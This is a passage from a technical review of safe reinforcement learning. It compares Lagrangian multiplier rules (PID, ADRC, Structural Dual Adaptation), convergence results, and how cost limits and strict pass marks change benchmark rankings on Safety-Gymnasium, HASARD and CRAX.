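Moskovitz and colleagues use this idea in their method, ReLOAD, and prove that on some problems it fails if only one side is optimistic. PID changes only the rule for λ, but it could still damp the swings in the toy problem because its proportional gain was 0.2. An optimistic multiplier amounts to adding a proportional term with the same gain as K_I, only 0.01. That roughly stops the swings from growing but does not shrink them.

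Several methods now have proofs of last-iterate convergence. The table gives the approximate number of policy updates needed to get within ε of both the best reward and the constraint, leaving out constants and most logarithms:

| Method | Updates needed | Main conditions or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLOAD | Not specified | The proof treats visit frequencies, not network weights |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | Every action keeps a small minimum probability |
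| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | Training can start in any state, and all optimal policies visit states equally often |
| Lu and colleagues | 1/ε^3.5 | No condition on starting states |

Reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many updates at a rate of 1/ε⁶, and about 3,200 times as many at 1/ε^3.5. Lu and colleagues point out that the optimistic rate, which looks far better than either, depends on constants that may be unbounded.

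Their own analysis starts from a nested method, which nearly solves the policy problem for each value of λ before changing λ. This method needs only about 1/ε² updates in total, but its inner loop is cumbersome. They show that one policy step per change of λ is enough, given a good initial policy. With K steps per change, the exponent of 1/ε is 2 + 3/2^K, so taking two steps instead of one lowers it from 3.5 to 2.75.

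Ding and colleagues also ran a small comparison of four methods, all with the same step size. An ordinary Lagrangian method ended on a policy that violated the constraint. Both of their own methods ended on policies that satisfied it and earned close to the best reward. PID Lagrangian barely oscillated but earned much less. PID depends heavily on its gains, so a single setting is a weak test of it.

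Deep networks break several assumptions of these proofs. The basic versions assume that every state has its own set of action probabilities and that each policy's expected reward and cost are known exactly. A network shares its weights across states, so improving one behaviour can damage another. Training also estimates cost from a noisy batch of episodes. The condition on starting states is hard to meet too, because in Point it would mean that an episode could begin at any position and speed.

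Lu and colleagues extend their result to policies built from a fixed set of features, but only if the approximation error is at most about ε⁴, or 0.0001 for ε = 0.1. In the corresponding result from Ding and colleagues, the limit is ε⁸. Neither result covers deep networks, so the support for using these methods with neural policies comes from experiments.

The same problem arises when developers train a language model to be helpful while keeping its safety scores above a threshold. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that people deploy the last iterate, while the standard guarantee covers only the average. They use optimistic updates for both the model and the multipliers. The last iterate would converge to an optimum if training could choose any distribution over answers. For an actual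 network, they prove only that it reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

### Two new rules for the multiplier

Other researchers keep the policy update unchanged and look for a better rule for setting λ. Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative to PID that borrows active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering.

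The first is a moving target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit. Suppose cost starts at 75 and the limit is 25. The ordinary rule treats the whole gap of 50 as a violation at once, so λ rises sharply. Under ADRC, with a tightening speed of 0.1 and cost initially flat, the target is about 62 after 10 time units, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50. λ responds to the distance from this target, so ADRC allows some violation early on by design.

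The second part is an observer, which keeps a running estimate of everything other than λ that affects the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy. The rule corrects for this estimate. The full rule combines the three PID terms with an adjustment for the moving target, and PID is a special case of it.

These are the percentages of training in which cost was over the limit. The PID figures are the ones given earlier:

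| Base method | CarPush, PID | CarPush, ADRC | RacecarGoal, PID | RacecarGoal, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62 | 42 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 45 | 29 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 52 | 47 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 70 | 41 | 73 | 71 |

The gains are large for PPO and TRPO, and small for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal. Both parts of the method, the moving target and the observer gain, contribute. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, PPO violated the limit 33% of the time with the full rule, 65% without the moving target, 54% without the observer gain, and 79% with PID.

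Zhang and colleagues present ADRC as a way to avoid hand-tuning, because it estimates a safe observer gain during training. But its results still depend heavily on the other gains. On the same task, changing one of them from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, though even the higher rate is better than PID's.

They also scored final policies on Swimmer, a task with a speed limit. PPO with PID earned a reward of 30.1 at a cost of 22.4, and PPO with ADRC earned 29.4 at a cost of 16.8. Both costs are below the usual limit of 25, so PID would rank slightly ahead in a fixed-limit table. But PPO with PID violated the limit 28% of the time, compared with 14% for PPO with ADRC.

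Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start instead by asking which λ between zero and some maximum minimises the Lagrangian for a fixed policy. The part that depends on λ is λ(d − J_C), which is linear in λ. For policy A it is 25λ, so the answer is zero. For policy C it is −15λ, so the answer is the maximum, which they set to 10. The exact response therefore jumps from one end of the range to the other as cost crosses the limit, even when cost is measured without error. The ordinary update avoids the jump only by taking a small step toward the extreme each time.

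Adding λ²/(2β) to the expression makes λ change continuously with cost. The best λ is then β(J_C − d), capped at the maximum, when cost is over the limit, and zero otherwise. This is proportional control again, so it acts only after the policy has broken the limit. Structural Dual Adaptation adds a second cost signal, an average that gives more weight to episodes where reward minus λ times cost is high. λ becomes positive when the sum of the ordinary average and this weighted average (taken at λ = 0) exceeds d.

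If every episode has the same cost, the two averages are equal and the penalty starts at half the limit. With a limit of d = 25 and β = 0.1, a cost of 12.5 gives λ = 0, a cost of 20 gives λ = 1.5 and a cost of 25 gives λ = 2.5.

Aiming below the limit doesn't explain all of the benefit. Yu and colleagues tested this with a version that had a fixed early start at the same point. On Ant, a four-legged robot with a speed limit, that version was over the limit in 24.8% of updates, compared with 6.7% for the full method. On Swimmer, the figures were 74.1% and 27.1%.

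They also compared the method with PPO-Lagrangian over the whole of training:

| Task and method | Updates over the limit | Average overshoot | Average change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant, Structural Dual Adaptation | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d, Structural Dual Adaptation | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

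Cost became steadier while λ changed about ten times as much per update. The final scores on Ant show almost none of this. PPO-Lagrangian finished with a reward of 3,206 at a cost of 22.5, and the new method with 3,200 at 19.7, so a table that compares rewards under a fixed cost limit ranks PPO-Lagrangian first.

The new method did best on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act from camera images. It met the cost limit in all 18 settings and had the highest reward of any method that did so. Some of the margins look too large for a multiplier rule to explain. In one setting its reward was 19.5, compared with 9.7 for PPO with no constraint. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so either the penalty helped the agent find a better strategy or the new runs differed in some other way from the archived runs used as baselines.

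Training also provably converges when policies are stored as tables and λ responds weakly enough to changes in the policy. It converges to the constrained optimum only if β matches a value that depends on the optimal λ, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

Neither team varies the cost limit in its main sensitivity tests. Zhang and colleagues vary the gains and the speed of the moving target. Yu and colleagues vary β and the weighting of episodes. They keep the limit at 25 on the speed tasks and at 5 or 50 on HASARD, depending on the task. These tests therefore don't show whether the same rule would win on Ant at a limit of 10 or 50. That matters because a limit near either extreme leaves little oscillation to remove.

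### Where in the run to measure

Suppose a paper averages cost over the last 5% of training. If the A and C run lasts 1,000 updates, this window covers 50 of them, or six full cycles plus two updates. The average cost is then 24.8 or 25.6, depending on where training stops, which changes whether the run meets the cost limit. Slower swings make the average less reliable. If cost swings 20 above and below a limit of 25 over 63 updates, as in the toy oscillator, a 25-update window can give an average anywhere from about 10 to about 40. A window needs to cover several full swings before its average means much, and even then the average describes a mixture of policies, which nobody will deploy as a mixture.

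The alternative is to freeze the final policy and test it in fresh episodes. Tomilin and colleagues use 128. More episodes make the measurement more precise: if the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the mean is about 9.5 with 10 episodes and 2.7 with 128. But extra episodes can't correct for an unlucky stopping point. If training stops at policy C, they only give a more precise estimate of its average cost of 40.

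A run's average in training can also differ from its average in separate tests. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SafeOR-Gym*, a benchmark of nine industrial planning problems such as running power plants and managing stock. They trained eight methods and compared the average from the final round of training with the average from 10 evaluation episodes. They called a gap significant if it exceeded 100 in absolute terms and 30% in relative terms.

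Each of the eight methods had a significant gap, in reward or cost, on at least one problem. P3O and FOCOPS had gaps in cost on a maintenance scheduling task, with evaluation costs of 752 and 616 against a limit of 25. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were steadier elsewhere but had gaps when scheduling an air separation plant. Most of the problems are deterministic, so luck in the test layouts can't be the main cause. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that methods such as DDPG, which learn from stored experience, estimate cost from data that no longer match the current policy, and that P3O's penalty adapts late or unstably.

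Their threshold also misses many gaps that would matter in a table. A method with a cost of 20 in training and 110 in evaluation would go from safe to unsafe, but the difference of 90 is too small to count. They compare methods using the evaluation results, which is the better choice for judging what the trained policy will do.

Scores are hard to compare when they are measured in different ways. On HASARD, Yu and colleagues report that the agent earned a higher reward than human players in six of the 18 settings. The human figures are averages over 10 episodes of play, while the agent's figures summarise the end of training.

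A better check on an unsettled run is to save a series of late policies and evaluate each separately. Of 16 consecutive policies from the A and C run, 10 would break the limit, each by 15, which would show that the run hadn't settled. A researcher could then choose one of the safe policies to deploy, but should test it again on new episodes, because the policy that scores best out of 16 may have done so partly by luck.

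## How far does the cost limit decide which method wins?

Most of the comparisons so far used a single limit per task, very often 25. Changing the limit changes the problem each method has to solve, so it might also change the ranking. In the most thorough test of this, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues at Leiden University compared ways of setting λ on four tasks. In March 2026 they extended the study to eight tasks, with two limits for each.

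### What one more unit of cost buys

In the invented Point example, the robot can stay parked (reward 0, cost 0), drive around the hazards (reward 15, cost 20) or cut across them (reward 25, cost 60). On a graph of reward against cost, straight lines connect these three points in order, and the robot can reach any point on a line by mixing the two behaviours at its ends. Reward rises by 0.75 per unit of cost along the first line and by 0.25 along the second. Allowing a cost above 60 adds no further reward.

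Those two slopes are also the two values of λ at which the best behaviour changed. An agent that maximises reward minus λ times cost accepts more cost as long as each extra unit adds more than λ of reward, so it stops where the slope falls below λ. The slope at the limit is therefore the reward an ideal agent would gain from one more unit of allowed cost. Raising the limit by 10 would add 7.5 to its reward from a starting limit of 5, 2.5 from 30, and nothing from 70.

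This is why d alone is a poor measure of how restrictive a limit is. It is also a reason to expect different methods to win at different limits. Suppose a cautious method always keeps its cost 10 below the limit. It loses 7.5 of reward at a limit of 20, 2.5 at 60, and nothing at 80. Where reward rises steeply with the limit, methods that hit the limit precisely have the advantage, but this precision hardly matters where reward is flat, so methods that learn the task well do better there.

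### Drawing fronts from 25 prices

Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with λ fixed at each of 25 values to find where the steep and flat stretches lie on real tasks. The values were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They ran each value with ten seeds for 35 million steps and averaged reward and cost over the last 5% of training. A smoothed curve through the 25 points is an empirical Pareto front.

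Four of the eight tasks use the Point robot: Circle (drive laps without leaving a permitted zone), Goal, Button and Push. Each of the other four uses a simulated runner (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) that must move forward as fast as possible under a speed limit. The sweep took 2,000 runs. Another 480 runs were used to compare three ways of setting λ at two limits per task. All 2,480 runs used about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core processor.

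Three of the fronts have clearly different shapes:

- **Circle.** Reward climbs steeply until cost reaches about 20, and then levels off. A limit of 10 gives up a lot of reward, while raising a limit of 25 gains little.
- **Button.** The slope is roughly the same everywhere, so each unit of allowed cost is worth about as much as the one before.
- **Hopper.** The curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, much flatter from 25 to 300, and then steep again.

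An ideal agent couldn't produce the Hopper shape, because it could use a policy from the low-cost end of the flat stretch in some episodes and one from the high-cost end of the curve in others. The average would lie on a straight line above the flat stretch. Hopper's front therefore reflects what PPO learned, and better training might raise the flat stretch.

You can't compare the slopes of two tasks' fronts directly, because they depend on the units of reward. Spoor and colleagues note that the speed tasks have steeper fronts than the Point tasks and attribute this to differences in scale, but still conclude that the speed tasks' limits are more restrictive. That conclusion doesn't follow, because rewards on the speed tasks run into the thousands, and multiplying every reward on Goal by 100 would make its front 100 times steeper without making the limit any more restrictive. Dividing the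 rewards on each front by the reward of unconstrained PPO on the same task would make the comparison fairer.

The study offers another way to compare tasks, because it rescales the two parts of each policy update. It first stretches or shrinks the gradient for cost to the length of the gradient for reward, then gives cost the share λ/(1 + λ), as Stooke and colleagues did. At λ = 1 the two count equally on every task. These are the values of λ at which each smoothed cost curve crosses the limit, with the resulting share:

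| Task | λ at a limit of 25 | Share for cost | λ at a limit of 10 | Share for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 44% | 1.07 | 52% |
| Goal | 2.31 | 70% | 4.67 | 82% |
| Button | 4.33 | 81% | 7.95 | 89% |
| Push | 0.73 | 42% | 2.24 | 69% |

With the same cost limit of 25, the cost term makes up less than half of each update on Push and four fifths on Button. Spoor and colleagues conclude that there is no general rule of thumb for choosing the multiplier λ.

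### Who wins at which limit

The three contestants all train PPO. The first freezes λ at the value where the smoothed cost curve crosses the limit. The second adjusts λ with the ordinary update, which the study calls gradient ascent. The third uses PID. On the Point tasks the limits were 10 and 25, and on the speed tasks they were 25 and 400. The usual rule (highest reward within the limit) gives these winners:

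| | Gradient ascent | PID | Fixed λ | No method qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 5 tasks | 2 tasks | 1 task | – |
| Higher limit | 2 tasks | 4 tasks | 1 task | 1 task (Goal) |

You would recommend gradient ascent based on the lower cost limits, but PID based on the higher ones. Only Walker2d has the same winner at both limits. The results for the speed tasks show how these changes happen. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

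| Task and limit | Fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PID | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | Gradient ascent |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 | PID |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 | Gradient ascent |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 | Gradient ascent |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | PID |
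| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 | Fixed λ |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | PID |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 | Gradient ascent |

Some of these results fit the argument about slopes. On Hopper with a limit of 25, fixed λ had a cost about 19 below the limit, on the steep part of the front, and its reward was 390 lower than gradient ascent's. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, its cost was 116 below the limit, but it still had the highest reward.

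Fixed λ missed its target on nearly every speed task, with costs between 0.5 and 6.3 at a limit of 25. It also missed on Circle, where it ended at 4.75. The study attributes this to the smoothing of the curves that supplied the values of λ. A fixed λ also cannot correct a miss during training, whereas both of the other rules can. In the earlier version of the study, with four tasks and a limit of 25, gradient ascent matched the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attributed this to the very different path that training takes when λ can change.

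They also argue that how strict the cost limit is affects which update rule does best. The data support a weaker claim, that the winner at one limit is a poor predictor of the winner at another. It is much less clear that the limit caused the changes in ranking.

The margins between methods are small compared with the spread between runs. At a limit of 400 on Hopper, PID beat gradient ascent by 31 points of reward, with standard deviations of 160 and 141. Over ten seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 67, so the order could easily reverse in a repeat. On HalfCheetah at 400, fixed λ won by 723, but its standard deviation was 1,972 and the standard error of the difference is about 675. Seven tasks had a winner at both limits. If each winner had been picked at random from the three methods, two or three of those tasks would be expected to keep the same winner, compared with one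 in the study.

Button's front has about the same slope at a cost limit of 10 as at 25, so the two limits are about equally restrictive, yet the winner changed there too. On Goal, oddly, at least one method met the limit of 10, but none met the much easier limit of 25. To separate the effect of the limit from chance, researchers would have to repeat the comparison at the same limit with new seeds and count how often the winner changes.

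The PID column is a weak test of PID because the study used only one configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 each and no derivative term. Spoor and colleagues describe this as the most common choice in practice and list it as a limitation. With equal gains, the current violation adds no more to λ than one more update of the running total would. That was too little to damp the toy oscillator, and a gain of 0.0001 is far below those that worked in the 2020 experiments. The comparison between gradient ascent and PID is therefore largely between two settings of the running total, and it provides little evidence about whether damping helps more at some limits than at others.

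### One method at several limits

In a simpler experiment, Tomilin and colleagues ran one method, PPO-Lagrangian, in CRAX at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted its cost to the limit in every environment. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

You would expect this asymmetry from an ideal agent. If it used its best policy for a limit of 15 in half the episodes and its best policy for 35 in the other half, its average cost would be at most 25, and its average reward would be halfway between those of the two policies. The best reward at 25 is therefore at least that high, so raising the limit from 15 to 25 gains at least as much as raising it from 25 to 35. On the easiest versions of Humanoid Height (moving forward under a low ceiling) and Walker Pathway (stepping between hazards), even unconstrained PPO keeps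 its cost under 25, so a limit of 25 has no effect and raising it to 35 can't increase the reward.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) reports a similar test on the easiest level of its camera-based tasks, with one limit above the default and one below. PPO-Lagrangian again kept to each limit, and stricter limits again lowered its reward. In some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit, as would happen if the reward-cost front had a bend in it.

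Both tests show that the limit strongly affects a method's score. Neither can show that it affects the ranking, because they vary the limit only for PPO-Lagrangian. If every method lost the same share of its reward at a limit of 15, the ranking would not change.

Some evidence suggests that methods respond differently to changes in the cost limit. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, tests CPO and CUP, another method that corrects its policy toward the limit, on a task that limits motor power. Both methods were trained at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, with three seeds each. CPO earned less reward and played less accurately at the two strictest limits than at the two loosest. CUP showed no such pattern, and its final accuracy was lowest at the loosest limit. Neither method got its average cost below 4.32 in the 5 million steps allowed.

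A policy that satisfies a limit of 43.2 also satisfies a limit of 144, so loosening the limit can't lower the best achievable reward. CUP's result must therefore come from worse training or from having only three seeds. The Leiden results show the same pattern on Ant. When the limit rose from 25 to 400, gradient ascent's reward fell from 3,387 to 2,727 and PID's fell from 3,332 to 2,204, with a very large spread between runs at the higher limit.

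Tightening the limit can also raise a method's cost. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods at three limits in offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded behaviour and never acts during training. The paper's own method incurred less cost as the limit fell, but some of its rivals incurred more. Even if you doubt the paper's ranking, which puts its own method first, these increases mean you can't work out a method's result at one limit from its result at another.

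One plausible cause is tuning, since learning rates and gains chosen at a limit of 25 may not suit other limits. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) tests this directly by taking the settings of an agent trained at one limit and reusing them at others in the same environment. Its own method, e-COP, performed well across limits, while the other methods might have needed further tuning. It also found that the fluctuations of the Lagrangian methods were not tied to one particular limit. This is consistent with the argument of Moskovitz and colleagues that extreme limits suppress oscillation, since oscillation can still occur across a range of moderate limits.

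### One limit for every task, or one for each?

If a cost limit of 25 means something different on every task, the obvious remedy is to give each task its own limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue for this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* because a uniform limit tends to be too loose to constrain anything on simple tasks and too tight for any method to succeed on complex ones. They set limits of 5 for three speed tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button.

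They tested the argument by running everything again with a limit of 20. Their study is about agents that must learn the constraint from judgements of which of two episodes is safer, and whether each one is safe at all. (On the robot tasks a program makes these judgements from the true cost.) Three methods learn this way. PPO-BT uses the standard statistical model of preferences, RLSF learns to classify individual states as safe or unsafe, and PbCRL, the new method, pushes its estimates for unsafe episodes higher, so that it underestimates rare large costs less. PPO-Lagrangian sees the true cost and serves as a reference. These are the results on the two hardest tasks, with reward first and cost second:

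| Task and limit | PPO-Lagrangian | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 35 | 4.77 / 36.2 | 3.20 / 34.9 | 1.07 / 20.1 | 4.09 / 41.9 |
| Push, 20 | 1.81 / 19.8 | 1.77 / 20.7 | 0.73 / 14.4 | 1.90 / 28.2 |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 / 38.3 | 8.73 / 37.5 | −2.01 / 4.3 | 9.01 / 50.8 |
| Button, 20 | 2.62 / 18.5 | 1.78 / 19.1 | −2.73 / 3.4 | 1.97 / 25.7 |

Li and colleagues describe this as a collapse, with returns near zero for every method and the methods indistinguishable. That is nearly right for reward on Push, where three of the four methods earned between 1.77 and 1.90 at a limit of 20, compared with 3.20 to 4.77 at a limit of 35. But the methods still differed in cost, and PPO-BT showed its main weakness by overshooting the uniform limit by about 8 on Push and 6 on Button.

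The choice of limit also changed which method won some tasks. This comparison covers the three methods that learn the constraint, and a method could win only if its average cost was within the limit. PbCRL won five of the six tasks at the task-specific limits and four at the uniform limit. The winner changed from PbCRL to RLSF on HalfCheetah and Push, and from PPO-BT to PbCRL on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, PbCRL lost because its average cost was 20.25 and the limit was 20. PbCRL still won the most tasks overall, so the limit affected the result less than in the Leiden study. The uniform test does not report the spread between runs, so it is unclear which of the three changes would happen again.

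Whether a collapse counts against the limit depends on what the comparison is for. If the aim is to find out which algorithm is better designed, a limit of 35 or 40 is the better choice, because testing at a limit where every method earns almost no reward wastes computing time. But limits that grow with difficulty allow the robot to do twice as much harm on Button as on Goal, only because Button is harder. A factory operator who can tolerate a cost of 20 wouldn't accept a higher one just because the job is difficult. For that operator, the most important result in the table is that every method becomes nearly useless at 20.

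The limit used in training can also differ from the limit the agent has to meet. Because individual runs often exceed the limit even when the average doesn't, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Li and colleagues tried this with PPO-BT on Goal. The true limit was 20, and they trained with targets of 20, 18, 15 and 10. Stricter targets lowered the cost, but the trade-off between reward and cost was worse than PbCRL's. They add that this approach may not be possible when people's judgements define what is safe, because there is then no explicit limit to lower.

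### Who chooses the limits

The strongest objection to task-specific limits is that researchers can choose the ones that make their own method look best. Using the Leiden results, a supporter of PID could report Hopper at a limit of 400 and HalfCheetah and Ant at 25, and win all three. A supporter of gradient ascent could also win three of the four tasks by reporting Hopper at 25, Ant at 400 and Walker2d at either limit. Both would be quoting real averages from the same study and could defend each limit as suited to its task.

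None of the papers here gives evidence of that kind of selection. Li and colleagues published the uniform test themselves, although it was slightly less favourable to their method. Tomilin and colleagues used experiments and judgement to set HASARD's default limits, aiming for a substantial challenge with some margin for error. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that can train for any limit, but reports its main results for all methods at a single strict limit of 5. The paper states this openly and also examines how the trade-off changes as the limit rises. Even so, a reader who looks only at the main table may mistake the best method under strict limits for the best in general.

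A benchmark can remove most of this freedom by fixing several limits in advance. Spoor and colleagues recommend the following, choosing at least one limit on a steep part of each front and one on a flatter part:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

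The list does not include the usual limit of 25. Hopper gets three limits because its front has three stretches. The study compared winners at limits of 10, 25 and 400, so most of the limits listed here are new, and it is not yet known how often they would change a ranking. On Goal, the upper limit of 40 is not far below the cost of unconstrained PPO, about 48, so it will mostly test how well a method earns reward when the constraint is loose.

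The recommendations also share the weaknesses of the fronts they are based on, which come from PPO alone. In a preliminary test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues drew a second front with SAC, a method that learns from stored experience, using 15 values of λ and five seeds. Its shape differed from that of PPO's front, and PPO offered the better compromise. A limit on the flat part of PPO's front may therefore lie on a steep part of another method's. Spoor and colleagues also point out that a steep slope means the safety requirement reduces reward more there, not that the task is harder to learn.

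In the Leiden study, the second cost limit added 240 runs for three methods on eight tasks. The fronts needed 2,000 runs, but a benchmark's developers have to draw them only once.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure in offline research, constraint-variation evaluation, which scores each method at several limits and divides its cost by the limit, so any value up to 1 is a pass. Most methods need a separate training run for each limit. A few, including the one the paper proposes, take the limit as an input, so a single trained policy can handle all the limits. With these methods, checking a ranking at many limits takes less computation, and developers have less room to pick a limit that favors their method.

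## What does a strict pass mark do to a results table?

After setting a cost limit, designers still have to decide what counts as meeting it. The usual rule is strict, so with a limit of 25, an average cost of 24.9 passes and 25.1 fails. CRAX, the benchmark that Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, is good for testing this rule because it applies one limit to 24 settings. It also reports the reward and cost behind every verdict, so anyone can change the pass mark and recount the passes.

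### What CRAX measures

CRAX simulates robots on a graphics processor, which makes long training affordable. By the researchers' estimate, their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one processor and would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. There are eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty:

| Task | What the robot should do | What adds cost | How the task gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
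| Point Goal | Reach goals | Hazards | Some hazards become solid |
| Point Push | Push a block to a goal | Hazards | The goal starts to move |
| Point Circle | Orbit a fixed point | Leaving the arena, hazards | The arena shrinks and hazards appear |
| Reacher Reach | Touch a target with a robot arm | Hazards in the arm's way | 4, 7, then 10 hazards |
| Walker Pathway | Walk forward | Stepping in hazards, falling | Hazards stand closer together |
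| Humanoid Velocity | Move forward | Exceeding a speed | The permitted speed halves |
| Humanoid Height | Move forward | Rising above a low ceiling | The ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.00 metres |
| Spider Lift | Walk on six legs | Banned feet touching the ground | 2, 3, then 4 banned feet |

The comparison covers plain PPO and seven safe methods, six of them familiar: PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, FOCOPS, P3O, CRPO and Sauté. The seventh, PPOCost, subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight of 1 and ignores the cost limit. Each run lasts 500 million steps, and each average covers ten seeds. But nearly all the averages for Levels 2 and 3 match those of an earlier, five-seed version of the paper to the decimal, which suggests that the team reran only Level 1.

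"Safe %" is the share of tasks on which a method's average cost was below 25, and a "win" goes to the best earner among the methods that passed. These are the published totals over all 24 settings:

| Method | Wins | Safe % |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96 |
| PPO | 2 | 12 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50 |
| Sauté | 1 | 25 |

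Tomilin and colleagues conclude that P3O and FOCOPS are the strongest methods, though neither is best on every task. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 of the 24 settings but rarely earned much reward.

The win column doesn't show how large each win is. On Spider Lift at Level 3, where the robot may put only two of its six feet on the ground, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while the other four methods that met the limit scored 0.0. That win counts as much as FOCOPS's win on Point Push at the same level, where FOCOPS scored 40.8 and the next best safe method scored 5.9.

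### Counting Level 1 again

These are the results for Point Goal at Level 1, ordered by reward:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | Unsafe |
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | Unsafe |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | Safe, wins |
| PID Lagrangian | 34.0 | 24.9 | Safe |
| Sauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | Unsafe |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | Unsafe |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | Safe |
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 10.2 | Safe |

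FOCOPS had a higher reward than any other method, including PPO, but its cost was 0.1 over the limit. It therefore failed, as did PPO, whose cost was four times the limit. PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with 8% less reward than FOCOPS and a cost only 0.2 lower.

Now keep all the results at Level 1 and change only the pass mark, first to 25.5 and then to 30:

| Method | Wins, below 25 | Wins, up to 25.5 | Wins, up to 30 | Safe %, below 25 | Safe %, up to 25.5 | Safe %, up to 30 |
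|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| PPOCost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 0 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sauté | 1 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| P3O | 2 | 2 | 2 | 62 | 75 | 100 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 75 | 88 | 88 |
| CRPO | 1 | 1 | 2 | 75 | 88 | 100 |

Under the strict rule, PPO-Lagrangian ties with P3O for the most wins. With a pass mark of 25.5, it loses Point Goal to FOCOPS. At 30, it also loses Humanoid Velocity to CRPO, which earned a reward of 2,824 at a cost of 29.0, compared with PPO-Lagrangian's 2,443 at a cost of 12.0. Both looser pass marks raise PPO-Lagrangian's safety record to 100%, because its one failure under the strict rule was a cost of 25.3 on Point Circle.

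A slightly lower mark also changes the winners. At 24.5, PPOCost wins both Point Goal and Point Circle, although it had no wins at this level under the higher mark and does not target the limit.

The effect on the totals for all three levels is larger. P3O has 8 wins under the strict rule, 8 with a pass mark of 25.5 and 6 with a pass mark of 30. FOCOPS has 6, 5 and 6, and CRPO has 3, 5 and 7. Changing only the pass mark therefore moves CRPO from third place to first. One of the wins it gains is on Reacher Reach at Level 3, where it earned 140.0 at a cost listed in the table as 25.0. Under the strict rule, FOCOPS wins that task with 125.4 at a cost of 24.2. CRAX does not count a cost equal to the limit as safe, although the formal problem allows it.

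Sauté's win on Reacher Reach at Level 1 is doubtful for a different reason. It earned a reward of 176.6 in the main results but 24.8 in a separate test with the same settings and three seeds. The earlier version of the paper also reports 176.6, although the other methods' scores on that task have since changed. If the lower figure is right, FOCOPS wins the task, which brings its Level 1 wins to 2, 3 and 3 under the three pass marks.

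Every method trained toward a limit of 25, so the recount shows only how much the published ranking depends on where the pass mark is set.

### Why a good method lands on the line

When reward keeps rising with the permitted cost, the best policy has an average cost equal to the limit. A Lagrangian method that works perfectly will therefore have a true average cost of 25. Its measured average will fall slightly above or below that by chance, so it will fail a strict test about half the time. On eight such tasks, it would pass four on average and all eight only once in 256 attempts. A method that gave up reward by staying well below the limit would pass every time.

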